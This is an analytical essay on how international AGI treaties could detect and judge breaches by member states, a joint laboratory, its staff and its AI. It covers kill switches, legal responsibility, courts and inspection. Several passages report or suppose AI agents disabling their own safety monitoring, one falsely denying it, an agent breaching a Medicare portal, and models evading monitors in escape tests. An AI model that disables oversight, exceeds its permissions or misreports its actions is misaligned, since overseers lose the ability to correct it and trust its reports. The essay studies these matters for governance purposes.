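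A mistaken attack also becomes more likely as more states can act on their own judgement. Suppose five states can sabotage a data centre and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that an innocent one is a threat. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one state attacks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If three of the five had to agree first, it would fall to about 0.1%. The same rule would still catch 94% of dangerous projects if each state recognised them 80% of the time. Real governments share intelligence and would often make the same mistakes, so the benefit of voting would be smaller.

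International law offers little support for attacking on suspicion. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that it believed was meant for weapons. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors had not found it in breach. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter. Governments that attacked an unauthorised AI project in a country outside the AGI treaty would have an even weaker legal case, because they could not allege that the country had broken a rule against such projects.

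A major power could probably expect better treatment than Iraq. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would risk nuclear war, so a rival would have a strong reason to limit itself to covert sabotage. A small country could not retaliate on that scale, and it could do little to stop an American project that frightened it.

MAIM would also apply to the joint project. Intelsat for AGI would put half its computing power in the United States and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get decisively ahead of its competitors. If China stayed out, its government could conclude from this that the project was itself a bid for dominance. China would have no seat or treaty through which to object, and under MAIM it would then have a reason to sabotage the project.

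## Can the project itself or its members be found in breach?

Governments inside the joint project would also have reasons to suspect one another and the project itself. They would learn little from satellites and power meters, because many insider breaches would happen at sites where everyone expected frontier training.

### Five insider breaches

A member that ran a secret side project would have a head start, because some of its engineers would work at the joint project. Suppose twenty of them return home with a training method that needs a tenth of the usual compute. Their government uses it for a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which doesn't break the compute rule because the limit in Intelsat for AGI is 10²⁷. With older methods, the same model would have taken nine times the limit. Under the draft treaty that Forethought published, the project owns its work, so the other members could accuse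 the government of using the project's method. But they would have to show that the engineers had not developed it independently at home.

Hausenloy and colleagues anticipate some of this in their proposal for MAGIC. Non-compete clauses would bar scientists who leave from joining similar projects, and MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from signatory countries. But the clauses bind the scientists, so a judge would need another rule to find the government that hired them in breach.

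A host state could seize the data centres with soldiers, but an official order might be enough. An order to the project's American sites like the one that cut foreign nationals off from Claude Mythos 5 would shut the other members out of half the project's computing power while the American staff kept working. The planners of 1946 regarded interference with an international plant as the clearest possible danger signal, but such an order would come with a legal justification and perhaps an end date.

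The project would exceed its mandate if, for example, the members authorised a model for medical research but the managers trained one that could automate AI research, hoping to win approval once they had impressive results. The two training runs could look the same from outside.

Staff or contractors could also divert the project's models. Intelsat for AGI proposes that the project hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them. An administrator could copy a model's weights onto a hard drive and sell them, or the company could quietly use the model in its own products. Whether the company's use is a breach might depend on when it happened, because the members can vote to pass the commercial rights to a company, which would make its use lawful from then on.

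Finally, the project's AI could act outside its limits without anyone telling it to. An agent told to finish a set of experiments by Friday might switch off a monitoring program that was slowing it down. Investigators would have to work out whether its instructions had allowed this, and they might find that nobody had decided to turn the monitoring off.

### Limits that apply to the project

A judge can find that the project exceeded its mandate only if some limit applies to it. Most rules in a development monopoly apply only to everyone else. The exception is a ceiling, which is higher than the limit on everyone else and binds the project too.

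The clearest rule the project could break is the limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP per model in Tolga Bilge's Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation, which Scholefield and colleagues describe. The limit allows the joint laboratory 250 times as much computing per model as anyone else, but the largest training runs of 2026 already use about twelve times that limit. A judge could establish a breach by counting operations, without asking what the laboratory intended. But the operations would have to be counted inside the laboratory during the run, since 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in about a week.

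In CIGI's protocol, the ceiling is the line between "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI advances quickly but nobody has found a reliable way to control it. In that scenario, the joint laboratory would hold back from training the most powerful models it could. Below the ceiling, it could develop the models reserved for it, but only if the council authorised this on the agency's recommendation and the potential global benefits justified doing so.

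It would be easy to prove that the laboratory had no authorisation, but much harder to prove that a model belonged in the forbidden tier. To show how other industries set such a line, Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite nuclear plants, where the chance of severe core damage must typically be below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model with any confidence, so the finding would rest on the scientific commission's estimates.

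The protocol also leaves it unclear who could bring the laboratory before the adjudicator. The agency's monitoring and the adjudicator's disputes mainly concern states, and the laboratory is not one. A government might instead accuse the host, since every state must keep unacceptable AI systems out of its sphere of effective control, but the host would then be judged for something the laboratory did. The adjudicator's general power to rule on international law about AI risk might be broad enough to cover the laboratory, and one extra sentence in the protocol would settle whether it is.

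Intelsat for AGI sets no fixed ceiling on how capable the project's models can be. The project would follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments about which safeguards it needs before it builds more capable models. Two-thirds of the votes would be enough to adopt the policy, and presumably to change it. A judge could compare the project's conduct with the policy, but members with enough votes could first change the policy to allow the models they wanted to build.

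MAGIC relies on a promise to stop building whenever it cannot prove that its systems are safe. If kept, this promise could be stricter than any compute ceiling. But the managers would be assessing their own proof, and many would presumably want to continue. Hausenloy and colleagues give no outside body the power to inspect MAGIC, and say only that an international auditing mechanism "could be complementary". By contrast, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, lists a joint safety laboratory and a commission to monitor compliance as separate parts of a treaty. A separate commission would at least give somebody the job of receiving complaints about the laboratory, if its powers extended that far.

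Whether a seizure counts as a breach depends on whether the rules cover running models as well as training them. Under CIGI's protocol, only the joint laboratory may run the models reserved for it, so a host that seized the building and ran them for itself would be in breach immediately, even if it trained nothing. Under Intelsat for AGI, a member's main obligation is not to train above 10²⁷ FLOP without approval, and a host that only ran the finished models could stay within that limit.

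A host that seized the project would still be using the project's property, but the draft treaty does not list seizure as an offence. The treaty also has no procedure for expelling a member, although the original Intelsat had one. A non-member loses its good standing if it launches a cyberattack on a member, but this penalty cannot apply to a member that seizes the whole project, because members have no such status.

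### Should any laboratory be exempt?

Some critics oppose creating a joint laboratory at all, which would remove the problem of judging it. They argue that governments need a compute limit because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that this is as true of an international laboratory as of a company. A system that escapes human control is dangerous whoever built it. If training runs above the limit turn out to be safe, other countries will want to do them too. An exemption for the laboratory could also be hard to defend in public, since people may accept a ban on everyone more readily than a ban that exempts one privileged group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* avoids this difficulty by proposing a general halt.

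Supporters of a joint laboratory can reply that the risk depends on how a developer works as well as on how large its models are. Suppose each developer above the limit has a 1% chance a year of losing control of a system. With ten independent developers, the chance that at least one loses control in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With a single developer it is 1%, and possibly less because no rival is hurrying it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* adds that a proposal like MAGIC could spread the benefits of safe AI around the world while holding back the most dangerous systems until experts were confident about them.

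This reply works only if careful developers can reduce the risk. If every system above a certain size would escape despite any precautions, one laboratory would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Setting a ceiling means accepting that part of the objection, because it keeps the laboratory out of the range where nobody has good evidence of safety. The remaining disagreement is about where to put the ceiling and who supervises the work below it. Even the ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could exempt some runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, under an international agency's oversight. The objection is much stronger against MAGIC, where only the laboratory's own judgement would keep it from going too far.

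### Stopping a defector without a finding

MacAskill's main protection against a seizure does not require anyone to find a breach. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres, for use if the United States takes full control of the sites after the project has created AGI. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the models' weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would take six of the nine founders.

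One way to do this is secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with a key, which is just a very large number, and then use the key as the starting point of a curve:

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *k* is the key and the other five coefficients are random. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve from their points and find *k* by setting *x* to zero. Five founders would learn nothing about *k*, because in the arithmetic that cryptographers use, five points are consistent with every possible key.

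The United States would therefore need five other founders to help unlock a stored model. If it seized the American sites, six of the remaining eight founders could unlock the weights and continue with the half of the computing power outside the United States. But chips normally need the decrypted weights in memory to run a model, so any model in daily use would already be unlocked inside American buildings on the day of the seizure. The other founders would have to use their kill switches before anybody copied it. Soldiers who controlled the building could also give engineers time to disconnect the switches.

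The United States could use its vote to block any enforcement decision against itself, but not to stop another founder from using a kill switch. But a founder that uses a switch does not have to prove anything. It might stop the project because it had misread an intercepted message or wanted a better deal on chips. MacAskill does not specify whether one founder could act alone. The draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the divided weights, so it has no rule about when a founder may use a switch or what it owes the others if it does so without good reason. The members could add a rule that lets a founder stop a data centre immediately but requires it to justify this to an independent body within a few days.

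### Who is legally responsible?

If the founding treaty has no rule, general international law may supply one. The UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011) contains 67 articles on when an organisation, or a state involved in its conduct, is responsible for a wrong. Under Article 4, an organisation commits a wrong when an act or omission is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. The table applies the Articles to the five insider breaches.

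| Insider breach | Who would probably be responsible | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A member's secret side project | The member | The conduct is the state's own, so the ordinary law of state responsibility applies |
| Seizure by the host state | The host state | Guards lent to the project act for the project only while it has effective control over them (Article 7) |
| Project exceeding its mandate | The project | An organisation can breach obligations that it owes its members under its own rules (Article 10) |
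| Diversion by staff or a contractor | The project if they acted in an official capacity, otherwise the person or company | An organisation is responsible for its agents even when they disobey instructions (Article 8), and a contractor can be an agent (Article 2) |
| AI acting outside its limits | Probably the project | An agent is a "person or entity" with a role in the organisation's work, which may or may not include software |

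An administrator who secretly sold a model would probably be acting as a private person. The project could still be responsible for poor security if the treaty required it to protect the model's weights. AI agents are harder to fit into the Articles. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about agents that would obey the text of treaties, examines how far states would be responsible for what such agents did. The founding treaty could avoid much of this uncertainty by making the project responsible for whatever its systems do, regardless of what anyone intended.

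Under the Articles, the project also could not evade its ceiling by delegating. If it authorised a member to train a model that the project could not lawfully train, and the member did so because of that authorisation, the project would be responsible under Article 17.

They are less useful against a member that dominates the project. If the United States used its majority in Intelsat for AGI to make the project do something unlawful, a country harmed as a result could hold the project responsible. But under Article 59, a member is not responsible for directing the wrong merely because of acts that followed the organisation's rules. The United States could also be held responsible if it coerced the project or used it to get round a promise of its own, for example by having the project build a weapon it had agreed not to build.

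A member that believed the project had broken its rules could demand that the project end the breach, even if the breach had not specifically harmed that member. But the member could not simply withhold chips or money it owed. Article 52 allows countermeasures against a breach of an organisation's rules only if those rules provide for them. This is another reason to write the kill switches into the treaty, since a founder that used one would then be exercising a right and would not need to defend its action as a countermeasure.

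The Articles carry less weight than a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them and left open whether to adopt them in some other form. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) acknowledges that there was limited practice to draw on, partly because organisations rarely take disputes to a third party. Gulati notes that some lawyers thought there was too little practice for the Commission to draft articles at all. Article 64 also lets an organisation's own rules take precedence, so an AGI treaty could replace most of the Articles with clearer rules, and it would be sensible to do so.

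### Finding a court

There might be no court that can rule on even a clear breach. Only states can be parties before the International Court of Justice, so an international organisation can give the court information but cannot sue or be sued there. The International Law Commission has described this as the most obvious obstacle in disputes of this kind. Companies and individuals cannot bring cases either, according to the court's *The Court at a glance*, although a government may take up its citizen's complaint against another state.

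The members could still sue one another at the International Court of Justice if the treaty gave the court jurisdiction. Japan could bring a case against the United States for seizing the data centres, but not against the project for training a model above its ceiling. The UN cannot be sued there either, but in some disputes about its own immunity it asks the court for an advisory opinion, which a 1946 convention commits both sides to accept. An AGI project could do the same only with the UN's help, because the UN Charter lets only UN bodies and agencies request these opinions.

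National courts often cannot hear claims against international organisations either, because these organisations generally have immunity from lawsuits. Without immunity, a host state could control an organisation through its judges, a serious danger for a project with half its computing power in one country. But immunity can leave victims with no court to hear their claims. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, an epidemic killed about 10,000 people, and American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN was immune.

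Oyarzabal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, points out that disputes between international organisations and private parties are far more common than disputes between organisations and states. He wants the Commission to give effect to both immunity and access to justice. On 29 May, Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, introduced twelve draft guidelines on the subject. The guidelines would not bind an AGI project, but its founders could use them when writing their own rules.

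American law now protects international organisations somewhat less than it once did. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that the main American statute on their immunity gives them only the immunity that foreign governments have, and foreign governments can be sued over their commercial activities. A hospital that paid for the project's AI and lost its records to a runaway agent might therefore be able to sue in the United States, unless the founding treaty granted the project fuller immunity. A contract case would help the hospital recover its losses, but it would not decide whether the project had broken its ceiling.

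### The Seabed Authority's Enterprise

The law of the sea offers the closest precedent for judging an international monopoly's own operator. The International Seabed Authority would both license mining and take part in it through its mining arm, the Enterprise. To limit this conflict of interest, a 1994 agreement on implementing the Law of the Sea convention placed the Enterprise under the same obligations as other contractors. The Enterprise can mine only after the Authority approves its plan of work, which then becomes a contract between the two.

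Judges can enforce that contract. The Seabed Disputes Chamber can hear disputes between the parties to a mining contract, including the Enterprise, states and private companies. A state can also bring a case against the Authority for violating the convention, exceeding its jurisdiction or misusing its powers. People can sue the Enterprise in the national courts of a member country where it has an office or does business, but nobody can seize its property before a final judgment.

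An AGI treaty could adopt most of this. The agency enforcing the monopoly would give the joint laboratory a contract setting its maximum compute, permitted uses and required records. If the laboratory exceeded its compute limit, the agency or any member state could take it to a tribunal. The tribunal could check the laboratory's conduct against the contract, whereas a judge under MAGIC would have no such document.

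The drafters of an AGI treaty might also want to copy the limits on the Chamber's powers. The Chamber may not substitute its own discretion for the Authority's, or declare the Authority's regulations invalid. A similar tribunal for AI could decide whether the laboratory had exceeded its ceiling, but not whether the ceiling was sensible. Judges who know little about AI are probably better suited to that narrower question, though this limit would leave the members free to set a reckless ceiling.

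The Enterprise is less separate from its regulator, the Authority, than the contract suggests, because the Authority's secretariat performs the Enterprise's functions until the Enterprise can operate independently. The Enterprise has never mined anything, so nobody knows whether the Authority would enforce a contract against it.

The Enterprise was also supposed to have competitors, so other contractors could continue mining if the Chamber stopped it. If a tribunal shut down the only lawful AGI laboratory, the members would lose the benefits they had given up their own projects to get, and some would fear that a hidden rival was catching up. The judges would be under great pressure to clear the laboratory. They would find it easier to rule honestly if they could order something short of closure, such as deleting one model or suspending one training run.

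### What an inspector could learn from inside

A tribunal would need to know what had happened inside the project, and events at AI companies in 2026 suggest how difficult that could be. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, so a developer can detect and report embarrassing behaviour by its own systems. But in one case an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and the government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A three-month delay would give a laboratory with 100,000 H100s time to complete about twelve training runs at Bilge's ceiling.

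Later in October, OpenAI described two cases much like that of the invented agent with the Friday deadline. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An inspector of the joint project could not rely on an agent's account of its own actions, and the engineers might not have a better one.

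The inspector's other evidence may be getting weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where models were told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute concluded that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning.

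These results come from tests, and a model may behave differently in ordinary work. Even so, an inspector should see both the actions and the written reasoning of the project's AI, in logs that neither the AI nor the managers can edit. A tribunal should be careful about treating a log with no sign of a breach as proof that none occurred.

People inside the project might notice breaches that the logs missed, but they would need a safe way to report them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its policies on sensitive information. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating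 with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

The public accounts do not settle who is right, but a joint project could avoid this kind of dispute by stating in advance what its staff may tell an outside evaluator. The three researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing about safety. If so, a clear rule would help remaining staff as much as the person with something to report.

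MAGIC's staff would take a much greater risk by speaking out. They could go to prison for disclosing classified information, and the monopoly would leave no other frontier laboratory to hire them. They would also know less, because MAGIC would divide its scientists into compartments, and each scientist might see only a harmless-looking part of a breach. The secrecy would help prevent a model from leaking, which could do enormous damage. But the members could protect the models and still let any employee report a suspected breach to the agency or the tribunal without asking a manager first.

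A more direct solution is to station outside evaluators inside the project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would do this at frontier laboratories and let the government block risky training. It would also make a laboratory wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei runs one of the few companies that could easily afford to comply, which is a reason for some suspicion when smaller companies would have to comply too. That matters less for a joint project, because it would have no lawful competitors.

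The waiting period would give a tribunal time to hold a hearing before the project used a disputed model to build a stronger one. The evaluators would have to work for the agency, because a laboratory that employed them could dismiss them. They would need to monitor the operation count during a run and have the authority to pause it. If the count passed 2.5 × 10²⁵ under Bilge's treaty, they could pause the run the same day and send the tribunal the figures.
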